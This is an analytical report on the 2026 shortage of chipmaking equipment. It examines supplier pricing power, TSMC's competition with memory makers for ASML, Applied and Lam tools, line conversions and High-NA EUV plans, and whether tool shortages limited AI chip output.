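Suppliers with direct competitors have more to lose from raising prices than ASML does. For example, an etcher maker that sells TSMC $1 billion of tools a year would gain $100 million if TSMC paid a 10% price increase in full for one year of shortage. But TSMC might respond by moving 5% of those purchases to a rival for the five years of the next node. At a 50% gross margin, the supplier would then lose $125 million in gross profit, $25 million more than it gained from the increase.

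Suppliers can also benefit from scarcity without announcing a price increase. They can ask for larger deposits, earlier commitments or bigger orders of upgrades and services. They can also stop giving discounts, which raises the price customers pay. Outsiders would find all of these hard to see in published results.

### Deposits and commitments

Applied's largest customers now give it forecasts up to eight quarters ahead, according to 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026), an article generated with AI from third-party data. Dickerson also told analysts that Applied was working more closely with customers and its own suppliers to coordinate capacity. Even if the forecasts are not binding, having them that far ahead would help Applied reserve parts with very long lead times.

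Chipmakers' long-term agreements with their customers make the chipmakers more likely to be able to pay for their tools, but do not oblige TSMC to buy a particular number of scanners from ASML.

A deposit makes a customer less likely to cancel an order. If a customer has paid a nonrefundable 20% deposit on a $200 million machine, it still owes $160 million. It will go ahead with the purchase if the machine is worth more than that to it, even if demand has weakened since it placed the order. In a bad enough downturn, canceling could still be cheaper. The terms of ASML's down payments for individual customers are private.

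Toolmakers appear to need that commitment more than the cash. Applied generated $3.30 billion from operations in its latest quarter and returned $2.42 billion to shareholders, according to EconoTimes' *Applied Materials Reports $10.41 Billion Fiscal Fourth-Quarter Revenue* (2026). ASML bought back about €1.1 billion of shares in the second quarter. A company that lacked the money to expand would be unlikely to return so much to shareholders.

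ASML's cash flow also suggests that deposits were not covering the whole cost of expansion. It earned €2.9 billion in the second quarter, but its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was only €1.3 billion. Stocks of parts and unfinished machines can tie up cash when output is rising, but the timing of taxes and customer payments can also reduce cash flow, so one quarter's gap is only weak evidence.

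### Parts makers and local specialists

Some of the extra spending reaches much smaller companies. Makers of valves, pumps and ceramic parts sell to several toolmakers, so they can gain whichever one wins TSMC's order. In Japan, Lasertec makes machines that inspect EUV masks, and Disco benefits from the additional grinding and cutting that HBM requires. Taiwanese specialists include Gudeng Precision, which makes protective pods for EUV masks, and Grand Process Technology, which makes wet-processing tools for advanced packaging.

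Even the maker of a cheap part can have leverage during a shortage. If a $5 million etcher is missing only a $50,000 valve, the toolmaker would gladly pay twice as much for the valve to ship the machine on time. But the valve maker, like the etcher maker, has to choose how far to exploit the shortage. If it charges as much as it can, its customer has a reason to approve a second supplier once there is time to test one.

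Specialists that sell mostly to TSMC are in a weaker position than ASML. They can grow quickly when TSMC expands its packaging plants, but TSMC may be the only customer large enough to fill their factories. They are more likely to gain from higher volume than from higher prices, and they have fewer other buyers if TSMC changes its packaging method.

TSMC plans to make it easier for suppliers to get new products approved. It is preparing a site in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, for testing new equipment and materials, and expects the site to improve validation efficiency by 25–50%. Validation requires trial wafers. On a working production line, these take up machine time that TSMC could use for customers' chips, and a bad result can contaminate expensive equipment. A separate site would let suppliers test more and interrupt production less.

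The percentage could mean two things. If TSMC expects to complete 25–50% more trials in the same time, work that used to take 12 months would take about eight to ten. If it expects to cut the time itself by 25–50%, the same work would take six to nine. Either would help a small supplier, which may have to pay its engineers for a year before its first order.

The site could also shift some bargaining power back to TSMC. Once TSMC has approved a second maker of a valve, a cleaning tool or a chemical, it can buy from whichever has capacity and use the competition between them to negotiate lower prices. It cannot do this with EUV scanners, which only one company makes. The site is still being planned, so it could do little to ease the 2026 shortage.

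### If AI spending falls

The same few chipmakers buy most of the advanced equipment, and their plans increasingly depend on AI. ASML's system sales were split almost evenly between processors and memory in the second quarter, but the two markets share a risk because AI processors and HBM go into the same servers. If cloud companies cancelled those servers, TSMC and the memory makers would probably cut their equipment orders at the same time.

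If sales fell, suppliers' profits would fall faster. Applied had an operating margin of 35.1% in its latest quarter (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*). A company with a similar margin might have revenue of 100, costs that vary with output of 35, and fixed costs of 30, leaving an operating profit of 35. If revenue dropped 30%, variable costs would fall to 24.5 and profit to 15.5, a 56% decline. If the company had just expanded, its fixed costs would be higher and its profit would fall further.

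Servicing installed machines gives suppliers some protection against a drop in orders, because chipmakers need to maintain their machines even when they stop buying new ones. Upgrades are less dependable, because a chipmaker with idle scanners has little reason to pay to make them faster. Part of the €3.29 billion that ASML earned from services and upgrades could therefore disappear at the same time as its orders for new machines.

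### Full order books and falling shares

Investors were already worrying about such a fall while toolmakers reported record sales. *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that ASML's shares fell on 14 October, the day the company raised the bottom of its annual forecast and warned of two more years of shortage. Applied's shares barely moved after it reported a record quarter in November, according to Ehsan's *Applied Materials Says Chip Demand Remains “Much Higher Than Supply”* (2026). UBS and Bank of America lowered their price targets for Applied but kept their buy recommendations.

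The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The index includes chip designers and chipmakers as well as toolmakers, so it doesn't show how much equipment companies alone lost. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), linked the sharp drop on 5 November to worries about how companies would finance AI spending and what it would earn them. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

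A full order book does not protect a share price against such worries, because it covers only the next year or two. A simple formula for the value of a company whose profit grows at a steady rate is:

value = next year's profit ÷ (return investors require − growth rate)

If the company earns a profit of 10 next year, its profit grows 4% a year and investors require a 9% return, it is worth 200. The first two years of profit account for only about 18 of that. If investors lower their estimate of long-term growth to 2.3%, the value falls by a quarter, to about 150, even though next year's profit is the same. In this example, a toolmaker's shares could fall by a quarter even if it delivered every machine in its backlog on time.

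The fall in shares is therefore weak evidence that the tool shortage was ending. Investors may have expected orders to shrink in 2028 or 2029, or they may have paid too much for the shares earlier. Applied's shares fell with those of its peers in early December, despite its strong forecast for 2027. They were also cheaper than Lam's and KLA's, a discount that Ehsan thinks restrictions on sales to China cannot fully explain.

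## How do chipmakers compete for tools and stretch the ones they have?

TSMC probably buys about a quarter of the world's chipmaking equipment. Memory makers, rival processor makers and Chinese companies buy most of the rest, often from the same suppliers. To make more chips, TSMC can try to buy a larger share of new tools or increase output from the tools it already owns.

### TSMC's share of world equipment spending

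In July 2026 the industry association SEMI (2026) forecast that toolmakers would sell $165.9 billion of equipment that year, 23.2% more than in 2025. If TSMC spends 70% of the midpoint of its capex guidance on tools, it would account for about $43 billion, or 26%, of those forecast sales. Its share would be 22% if it spends 60% of the budget on tools and 30% if it spends 80%.

It would have been hard to meet TSMC's full tool forecast in 2026. Buying 1.9 times as many tools as planned would have cost about $34 billion extra at January's prices, while SEMI expected tool sales to all chipmakers to grow by only $31 billion. TSMC could have received that many tools only if other buyers had received fewer than in 2025.

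SEMI's forecasts have risen quickly too. Its October forecast, reported in Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026), puts spending on equipment for 300-millimetre fabs at $149 billion in 2026, up 31%, and $227 billion in 2029. In April, SEMI expected spending to first pass $150 billion in 2027 and to reach $172 billion in 2029, according to AAP's *SEMI Projects Double-Digit Growth in Global 300mm Fab Equipment Spending*. Its forecast for 2029 rose by about a third in six months. These forecasts leave out testing and packaging equipment, so they are not directly comparable with July's total.

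### The other buyers

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips. Samsung also makes processors for other companies, and Intel is trying to do the same. The main Chinese buyers include SMIC, which makes chips to other companies' designs; CXMT, which makes DRAM; and YMTC, which makes NAND, the flash memory used for storage.

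SEMI's July forecast splits spending on wafer-processing tools by the type of chip they will make. *SEMI上修2026全球半導體設備展望，銷售額度創新高* (李, 2026) gives the 2026 and 2028 figures below, and the 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates.

| Type of chip | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processors and other logic, including contract chipmaking | $65.6 billion | $78.0 billion | 18.9% | $104.7 billion |
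| DRAM | $27.9 billion | $38.8 billion | 39% | $56.9 billion |
| NAND | $10.6 billion | $13.9 billion | 30.7% | $20.8 billion |

Memory makers were adding about $14 billion to their tool purchases in 2026, compared with $12 billion for TSMC and all other logic chipmakers combined. Much of TSMC's new competition for tools therefore came from companies that do not compete with it for customers. TSMC is by far the largest buyer among logic chipmakers, accounting for nearly half of the $78 billion if about 85% of its tool spending is for wafer processing.

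Company budgets are harder to compare because they include buildings and cover different periods. In December 2025, Micron planned to spend about $20 billion in the fiscal year ending August 2026, and it later raised that budget. Intel said in January that its 2026 spending would be about the same as, or slightly below, the roughly $18 billion it spent the year before. Samsung and SK Hynix invest in several kinds of chip, so even a full-year total would not show how many tools they were buying for HBM.

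Memory makers are likely to remain large buyers. In a July letter to the US government, SEMI said the industry expected to expand memory production capacity by 19% a year, according to *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (Deutscher, 2026). If a chipmaker also replaces 2% of its tools each year, 19% growth requires new tools equal to 21% of its existing capacity. At 7% growth, which is closer to TSMC's historical rate, it would need 9%.

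Terafab could become another very large buyer. *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (Zafar, 2026) reports that ASML's Christophe Fouquet called it a major project and compared it with planned "million-of-wafer" DRAM fabs in Korea. Zafar takes this to mean millions of wafers a month, though the quoted remark does not specify a time period. TSMC's entire capacity is about 1.4 million 12-inch wafers a month. If one EUV scanner supports 5,000 wafers a month, a fab making a million would need 200 scanners, about three times as many as ASML expected to ship in 2026. A project of that size would have to install its tools over many years.

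Fouquet also said that chipmakers had been slow to respond to AI companies' requests, starting only at the end of 2025. Many chipmakers therefore began looking for more tools at about the same time.

### Which machines TSMC and memory makers both need

The overlap is greatest for DRAM. NAND makers stack memory cells in hundreds of layers instead of making each cell much smaller, so they need a lot of deposition and etching but no EUV.

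| Equipment | TSMC's processors | DRAM and HBM | NAND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV scanners | Many layers | A few layers in newer chips | Not needed |
| Immersion scanners | Many layers | Many layers | Some layers |
| Deposition tools and etchers | Transistors and wiring | Memory cells and holes through stacked chips | Very deep holes through many layers |
| Grinders and bonders | Joining processors and HBM | Thinning and stacking memory | Thinning and stacking in ordinary packages |
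| Testers | Processor models | Memory models | Memory models |

Two chipmakers can compete for a toolmaker's capacity even if they need different machines. An etcher for DRAM may have different chambers from one for TSMC's N2 process, but both need valves, pumps and engineers to install them. A toolmaker can build fewer memory etchers next quarter and more of the kind TSMC needs, though it cannot simply send TSMC a finished memory etcher.

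High memory prices help memory makers compete with TSMC for these tools. In TSMC's July earnings call, C.C. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. A memory maker with such margins can afford to pay more to get a tool early. TSMC can offer more predictable orders, since memory prices and investment have historically fluctuated much more than its own.

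### Export controls on China

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The effect on TSMC's access to tools differs by type of machine.

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship EUV scanners to China, so Chinese chipmakers buy none of the machines that are hardest to replace. The more capable immersion scanners also need export licences. American rules restrict tools for advanced processors and memory, but Chinese companies can still buy much of the equipment for older kinds of chips. China remained the largest equipment market in SEMI's July forecast, although China Money Network's *China Leads Growth Surge in Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales* (2026) reports that SEMI expected growth there to slow.

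Stricter controls would free some capacity for TSMC, but less than China's share of sales suggests. An older scanner meant for a Chinese fab that makes car chips would be little use on an N2 line, though cancelling the order could still free parts, factory space and installation engineers. The benefit would probably be greater for etchers and deposition tools, whose makers can adapt a common design for different customers.

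An expected fall in Chinese demand can also reduce supply for everyone else, as it did for immersion scanners in the first half of 2026.

The controls also affect foreign companies' fabs in China. Since the start of 2026, TSMC's fab in Nanjing and those of Samsung and SK Hynix have needed annual American licences for US equipment. The requirement makes these fabs less attractive to expand but doesn't reduce the companies' need for tools elsewhere.

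### How toolmakers share out scarce machines

Toolmakers do not publish how they allocate delivery slots. The order date clearly matters, since customers are trying to book EUV scanners years ahead. But ASML's plans also allow for Terafab, so a new buyer can get a slot without a record of large purchases.

The rule a toolmaker uses to allocate machines could change how many each chipmaker gets. Suppose a toolmaker can build 85 machines. One chipmaker orders 50, its rivals order the other 35, and the first chipmaker then asks for 20 more. If the toolmaker fills orders by date, the first chipmaker gets 50. If it divides the machines in proportion to total requests, the first chipmaker gets 57 and its rivals get 28. TSMC's tool forecast rose through the first half of 2026, so a strict queue would have put its additional requests behind its rivals' earlier orders.

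A toolmaker probably also considers whether a customer's cleanroom will be ready. If Samsung's is three months late and TSMC's is finished, delivering to TSMC first does Samsung little harm. Contracts may limit such changes, and machines configured for one customer may not suit another. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell how often toolmakers rearrange deliveries or whether TSMC's size gets it an earlier place in the queue.

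Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan asked Wei on TSMC's July call whether he worried that competitors would take more EUV slots and build large amounts of capacity. Wei replied that success depended on technology, manufacturing and customer trust, and that there was "no shortcut". He said money and government support were welcome but mattered less.

Customers need years to switch manufacturers, which is a good reason to doubt that Samsung or Intel could quickly win TSMC's customers by buying scanners. But TSMC may still not get all the scanners it wants, and a memory maker that takes a scanner slot can delay TSMC's expansion without winning any of its customers. Wei did tell another analyst that TSMC considers competition whenever it plans capacity.

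### Converting N5 lines to N3

TSMC can add N3 capacity without waiting for a full set of new tools by converting N5 equipment in Taiwan. Many N5 machines can also make N3 chips because both nodes use the same basic type of transistor, in which the gate wraps over a thin upright fin of silicon. Converting N5 lines to N2 would be harder because N2 uses a different transistor structure.

TSMC has not described the conversion in detail, but it would normally involve these steps:

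1. Engineers stop starting N5 wafers on the selected tools and let those already in production finish.
2. They change the machines' settings, replace some chambers or other parts, and install any extra tools that N3 needs.
3. They run N3 trial wafers, measure the results and adjust the process until the yield is good enough for customers' chips.

Converting N5 capacity to N3 usually produces fewer N3 wafers than the N5 wafers it replaces. Suppose a group of EUV scanners can handle 140,000 passes a month. If an N5 wafer needs 14 passes and an N3 wafer needs 20, the scanners can support 10,000 N5 wafers a month but only 7,000 N3 wafers. To make 10,000 N3 wafers a month, TSMC would need 43% more EUV capacity, even if it had enough of everything else.

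Converting an N5 line to N3 gets TSMC N3 wafers sooner than building a new fab would. If the conversion stops production for three months and a new fab takes 30 months, the converted line can make 189,000 N3 wafers before the new fab opens. TSMC gives up 300,000 N5 wafers over the same 30 months. The exchange makes sense if an N3 wafer is worth at least 1.6 times as much as an N5 wafer, or if customers would not have used all of the N5 capacity.

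AI companies still use N5. Nvidia's H100, for example, is made on a version of it. Some conversions from N5 to N3 may therefore replace capacity for current AI chips with capacity for newer ones, so the number of additional N3 wafers overstates the gain in total supply.

TSMC's revenue is consistent with a shift from N5 to N3. N5 fell from 33% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 28% in the third, while N3 rose from 30% to 33%, according to the company's July figures and 张's transcript of the October call. Total revenue grew 16% in the same period, so N5 revenue was roughly flat and N3 revenue rose about 28%. New N3 tools, higher prices and changes in customers' orders could also explain much of this, so these figures don't show how many tools TSMC converted.

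### Moving work between nodes and raising output per tool

Wei also said that TSMC was using "flexible capacity support" among N7, N5 and N3, but did not explain how it worked. This may mean that a fab with spare machines carries out some steps for another. Some chips on TSMC's older 7-nanometre node, N7, need no EUV, so N7 lines rely heavily on immersion scanners. If an N3 line is short of immersion capacity, an N7 line might print some of the N3 chips' coarser wiring layers. The fabs would need a safe way to move partly finished wafers between buildings, and engineers would have to qualify the N7 tools for those layers.

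Moving work between fabs helps when they have different shortages, although it adds no machine time across the company. If one line has enough scanners for 10,000 wafers but etchers for only 8,000, spare etching time elsewhere can raise the line's output by up to 25%. Moving work does not relieve a shortage of EUV scanners if every fab is short of them.

TSMC is also trying to make more wafers with the tools it has. For one tool:

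passes per month = hours in the month × share of time available × passes per hour

If engineers raise the share of time a scanner is available from 88% to 90% and its speed by 3%, it can make 5.3% more passes. Across 100 scanners, that is equivalent to adding about five machines. Engineers can shorten maintenance, use fewer trial wafers or keep wafers ready so that the scanner is never idle. They can also buy upgrades from the toolmaker. These improvements raise the fab's output only if they apply to the tool that limits production.

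TSMC has capacity for more than 17 million wafers a year, so even a 1% increase would add at least 170,000 wafers, or about 14,000 a month. TSMC has not disclosed its actual gains, but in October Wei said it was also applying these improvements to N2.

Better use of existing tools can supply only a small part of TSMC's planned growth. An analyst on the July call cited the company's earlier plans to increase N2-family capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and combined N3 and N5 capacity by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. The first rate would nearly triple capacity in two years, and the second would triple it in five. Wei said the numbers were now bigger.

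### Using other companies' packaging capacity

TSMC's customers can also use packaging capacity outside the company. Firms such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor already offer some of the necessary steps, so TSMC can make a wafer and leave part of the packaging to them.

Intel's EMIB-T is an alternative to CoWoS. Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where neighbouring chips need dense connections, instead of placing all the chips on a large interposer. In July, Wei welcomed this option because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight. If Intel packages the chips, TSMC can still sell the wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

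Packaging chips at another company helps most if that company already has suitable tools and cleanroom space. If it has to buy new grinders, bonders and testers, it joins the same queue as TSMC. EMIB-T also makes the substrate more complicated, so it could ease the shortage of interposer capacity but put more pressure on substrate makers.

Some products cannot easily move to another packaging technology. TSMC was already making packages with a silicon area five times the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure, and Wei said in October that no competitor appeared able to match this. A customer would also have to redesign and retest its package before switching.

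### TSMC's talks about Terafab

Terafab could give TSMC more capacity instead of competing with it for tools. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC first publicly acknowledged talks with the project on 15 October. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that Wei was considering cooperation. TSMC had separately sent teams to Texas to assess whether to expand there, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*.

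Wei said several forms of cooperation were possible, but TSMC had to run the fab. This makes sense because a customer's design depends on TSMC's exact manufacturing process, and another operator would need access to its methods. In the transcript, Wei referred only to the relevant capacity and did not suggest that Terafab already had a working fab sitting unused, although 张 wrote in a summary that TSMC wanted to use Terafab's "idle" capacity.

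A finished Terafab building would shorten construction for TSMC, and any tools Terafab has on order could bring delivery slots that TSMC did not have. A building without tools would leave TSMC looking for the same scanners and etchers. Published accounts do not say how many tools Terafab has ordered or whether a partner could take over those orders.

Intel's role is another complication because a production line for its 14A process would need substantial changes before it could run a TSMC process. Intel joined the project earlier in 2026, and Musk said Tesla would use 14A there, according to Zafar. The companies could divide the site between them or change the original plan, but they had announced neither by mid-October.

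### Waiting until 2030 for High-NA EUV

TSMC plans to start volume production with High-NA EUV in 2030. These scanners cost about $400 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*, and can print details as small as 8 nanometres in one exposure, compared with 13 nanometres for a standard EUV scanner. The difference follows from the optics:

smallest detail = process factor × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

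Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 reduces the smallest printable detail from about 13 nanometres to 8, given the same EUV light and a process factor of 0.32.

Because of the smaller exposure area, large AI processors may need two exposures that engineers join very precisely. A larger mask would restore the full area. TSMC plans a pilot line for 6-by-12-inch masks in 2031 and aims for full readiness by 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*). Until then it will use ordinary 6-by-6-inch masks.

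Samsung has also committed to High-NA, according to *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* (Leong, 2026). Wei said in October that adopting it later than some competitors would not put TSMC at a disadvantage. Wei expected that by 2030 the technology would be mature enough, and its cost suitable, for volume production.

Waiting to adopt High-NA EUV will probably increase TSMC's demand for standard EUV scanners, mainly from its A14 generation onwards. Suppose a future process needs 20 standard EUV passes per wafer, including two for each of four fine layers. A fab making 25,000 wafers a month would need five standard scanners if each handled 100,000 passes a month. If High-NA printed each of those four layers in one pass, the fab would need three standard scanners, plus one High-NA scanner if that machine were equally fast. The saving would be smaller for very large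 chips because High-NA scanners expose a smaller area at a time.

The effect on the 2026 shortage is much smaller. TSMC designed N3 and N2 for standard scanners and could not quickly adapt them to High-NA. A sudden switch could even have reduced the supply of standard machines, because both types need Zeiss optics and ASML's assembly staff. A14 is due to enter volume production in 2028, so its extra demand would start to matter as TSMC equips the first A14 fabs.

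TSMC's choice also exposes it to higher prices for standard scanners. Shilov (2026), in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, says the company has made a big bet on them. If a standard machine costs $200 million, two cost as much as one High-NA scanner, and a 10% increase would add $40 million to the price of the pair. TSMC would also have to compare the machines' speed, the extra etching and deposition steps, and the difficulty of joining exposures.

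## Do tool shortages limit how many AI chips are made?

TSMC probably wanted more tools in 2026 than its suppliers could deliver. Whether that reduced the supply of AI chips depends on what else was scarce. An extra scanner would not increase output if finished wafers were already waiting for packaging, nor would an extra bonding machine if there were no memory to bond.

### When more tools would mean more chips

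A finished AI processor needs chips cut from a processor wafer, stacks of HBM, a substrate, time on a packaging line and time on a tester. The scarcest of these sets the total:

AI processors per month = the smallest number that wafers, packaging, HBM, substrates or testing can support

The figures below are invented, but they show how the limits interact.

| Input | Processors per month it can support | After adding 20% more packaging capacity |
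| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Packaging | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Substrates | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Testing | 115,000 | 115,000 |
| Output | 100,000 | 105,000 |

A tool shortage limits AI chip production only if more tools would have led to more finished processors. In this example, extra scanners would not raise output, because packaging is the binding constraint. Enough extra packaging tools to add 20% more capacity would raise output by only 5%, because HBM would then run short. When several inputs are almost equally scarce, every supplier can truthfully report that customers want more, even though buying more of any one input would raise output only slightly.

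Inventories make the test harder to apply because TSMC can store finished wafers while it waits for memory. A scanner that adds nothing to AI chip output this month may therefore add to it three months later.

Power and data centres limit how many chips customers can switch on, not how many TSMC can make. A power shortage would reduce chip production only if buyers with unused chips cut their orders.

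TSMC can also make more AI chips without new tools by giving them a larger share of its wafers. Suppose AI chips take 30 of every 100 wafers. If new tools raise the total to 108 and other customers' use falls from 70 to 65, AI chips get 43 wafers, 43% more than before, although total output has grown only 8%. Tools still limit AI chip output in this example if every wafer is sold, because a 109th wafer could have been used for AI chips.

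Something similar may have happened in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing rose 20% from the previous quarter, while smartphone revenue fell 4%. C.C. Wei said rising component prices were hurting consumer products. He also said TSMC was working with customers to balance its wafer supply among different AI chips and ordinary central processors (CPUs). Data centres need more CPUs for agentic AI, which carries out tasks over many steps, and TSMC makes those CPUs on the same advanced lines as AI chips.

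### TSMC's changing statements

Between late 2025 and the end of 2026, TSMC's executives named several different bottlenecks.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Wei | Advanced capacity is about three times short of major customers' plans |
| April 2026 | Wei | TSMC is trying to bring tool deliveries forward, but supply is very tight |
| 4 June | Wei | TSMC is trying not to become the bottleneck |
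| 12 June | Wei | What TSMC lacks most is talented staff |
| 16 July | Wendell Huang | TSMC foresees no bottlenecks to its expansion plans |
| 16 July | Wei | Tight packaging capacity limits customers' growth, and testers are short |
| 15 October | Huang | Tool supply is tight |
| 4 December | Wei | TSMC cannot make enough wafers because it does not get enough equipment |

According to Tom's Hardware, Wei made the November estimate at an awards ceremony in San Jose, where he joked about wearing a "No more wafers" T-shirt. Wafers were therefore already scarce before TSMC's tool forecast began to rise. A copy of the article on SemiWiki adds that the availability of EUV tools, power and qualified workers limited output, but this appears to be the reporter's judgement, not Wei's.

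After TSMC's annual meeting in June, Wei described supply as "a little bit tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He put it more strongly on the same occasion, saying that TSMC would need a long time to meet customers' demand (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*).

Huang's July statement was about TSMC's own plans, so it is consistent with a tool shortage. He said TSMC saw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it works with toolmakers well in advance. If toolmakers can deliver 100 machines and TSMC plans for 100, the plan has no bottleneck, even if customers want enough chips to justify 150. On the same call, Wei said the gap between demand and supply was "so big" that TSMC was building in Taiwan, America and Japan as fast as it could.

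Huang's change of tone in October may still reflect a real change. ASML had warned the day before that its planned capacity would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and TSMC had probably raised its own requirements since agreeing to its earlier delivery schedule. But Huang kept the 2026 spending range unchanged, which suggests TSMC still expected to receive most of the tools it had budgeted for that year.

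### Wei's joke about the toolmakers

On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in Phoenix, Arizona. President Trump and the heads of Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm attended, according to 凤凰网科技's *特朗普称美国将产出全球首批1.4纳米芯片，台积电魏哲家抛出两个玩笑* (2026). TSMC's C.C. Wei told the customers in the audience that he had no more wafers to give them.

三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026) gives the fullest account of what came next. Wei said (translated from Chinese) that TSMC had invited all its equipment suppliers "because they do not provide us with enough equipment". "That is why we cannot produce enough wafers," he added. He then pointed out Christophe Fouquet of ASML, Prabu Raja of Applied Materials and Tim Archer of Lam Research, and told customers to remember their faces and complain to them instead of TSMC.

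The headline of Shilov (2026), *'Remember his face'*, gives part of this in English. It calls all three men chief executives, but Raja runs Applied's semiconductor products group. The "good news and bad news" line in the article's description is the outlet's joke, not a quotation from Wei.

東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠* (2026) describes Wei's remarks as humorous and reports that he also said TSMC could not carry out its plans without its supply-chain partners. A few minutes later, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said she could not leave the stage without asking for more wafers.

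Wei was joking, but his remark agrees with what he said in April and June and with ASML's own forecasts. However, he had a reason to blame someone else, since he was facing customers who wanted more than TSMC could supply. He did not say how many tools were missing or when TSMC had expected them.

The three companies Wei picked mainly sell tools for making wafers, whereas in July he had complained about packaging and testers. The main limit may have moved from packaging to wafers in those five months, or he may just have chosen the best-known suppliers in the room.

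TSMC's own caution also contributed to the lack of wafers, so Shilov's headline goes further than the evidence when it calls tool shortages the "root cause". In November 2025 Wei believed capacity was far short of customers' plans, yet the budget TSMC set in January 2026 was only about a third higher than its 2025 spending. ASML sold fewer EUV scanners in 2024 and 2025 than it had once hoped, so it could probably have built more for a customer that ordered early enough. Fouquet has said chipmakers began responding to AI companies' requests only at the end of 2025.

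TSMC had good reasons to be careful about ordering tools. If it had ordered enough to triple its advanced capacity and AI spending had then fallen, it would have been left with idle fabs. By late 2026, however, it was too late to place those orders. With more tools, TSMC might well have made more wafers that year, even if the toolmakers had delivered everything they had promised.

Total capacity is fixed for the moment, so customers are competing for shares of it. At the ceremony, Wei asked what would happen to the others if one customer got all the capacity (何, 2026, *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能*).

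### Packaging and memory

Wei's July remark about packaging is the most direct evidence that scanners were not what limited AI chip production. If packaging was limiting customers' growth, most additional processor wafers would have gone into storage. The remark is weaker evidence that tools in general were not the limit, because packaging plants also need grinders, bonders and testers. More of those would have helped if TSMC had the space and staff to use them.

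Some shortages are outside TSMC's factories. Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for Google and other companies, says optical components and printed circuit boards limit its supply, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). The optical parts carry data between machines, and the boards connect the chips inside them. More scanners at TSMC would not increase the supply of either. But Broadcom also wanted more wafers, so several shortages seem to limit its supply at about the same level.

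The trade publication All About Industries similarly argues that the bottleneck across the industry is moving from processor chips to complete systems, including HBM, interposers, substrates and packages that can withstand heat.

HBM is probably the most important of these, because a large AI processor cannot work without it and only three companies make it in volume. Memory makers were rationing supply through long-term agreements and allocations in 2026, according to the July letter to the US government from SEMI (2026). A memory maker can produce more HBM by making less ordinary memory, just as TSMC can move wafers from phones to AI. PC and phone makers then have to pay more for ordinary memory or go without it.

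Making more HBM also requires more equipment. SEMI expected spending on DRAM tools for 300-millimetre fabs to rise 29% in 2026, to $37 billion. The letter projects that memory makers' equipment spending will grow 19% a year from 2024 to 2029. Deutscher's report of the letter incorrectly described this as growth in production capacity, which would have implied a faster expansion of memory supply.

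A tool shortage at SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron can cause a shortage of HBM. In that case, sending a scarce etcher to TSMC instead of a memory maker could reduce the number of finished AI processors. TSMC would make extra processor wafers that it could not yet use, and there would be less of the HBM needed to finish the processors.

### Cleanrooms, workers and power

A chipmaking tool adds no capacity until it is installed in a cleanroom. In January 2026, Lam Research told investors that a lack of cleanroom space was holding back that year's equipment spending across the industry. Lam expected a very good year, so it had little reason to make excuses for low sales by blaming its customers' buildings. If Lam was right, chipmakers could not have used many more tools in early 2026 even if suppliers had been able to deliver them.

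TSMC does not publish how many of its cleanrooms are waiting for tools, or how many finished tools are waiting for cleanrooms, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether tools or cleanroom space limits production at a particular fab.

TSMC's second Arizona fab is nearly a test case for whether tool shortages delay production. TSMC had finished building it by April 2026, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that tools would start moving in only in the fourth quarter, at least five months after construction ended. Late tools could explain the gap, but so could the work of fitting pipes, filters and power lines inside the finished building, or a schedule that TSMC had set long before. The schedule for volume production did not slip during 2026, which is slight evidence against a serious delay.

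The main limit on chip output is likely to shift from cleanroom space toward tools as TSMC finishes the nearly 20 plants it has under way, because each plant adds space that needs tools. If construction goes to plan, a shortage of space will be a less convincing explanation for limits on chip output in 2027 and 2028, when ASML expects to fall short of demand.

Tools also need people to install and run them. Suppose a crew can make 1,000 connections a week and each tool needs 50. If 30 tools arrive in a week, the crew can connect only 20, and ten have to wait. TSMC is short of both experienced construction workers and engineers. On 12 June, Wei said the company's most critical shortage was of talented people, according to the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026). He was visiting southern Taiwan with the country's president at the time. The visit was in the news for plans to attract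 and keep skilled workers, so he may have chosen a subject the government could act on.

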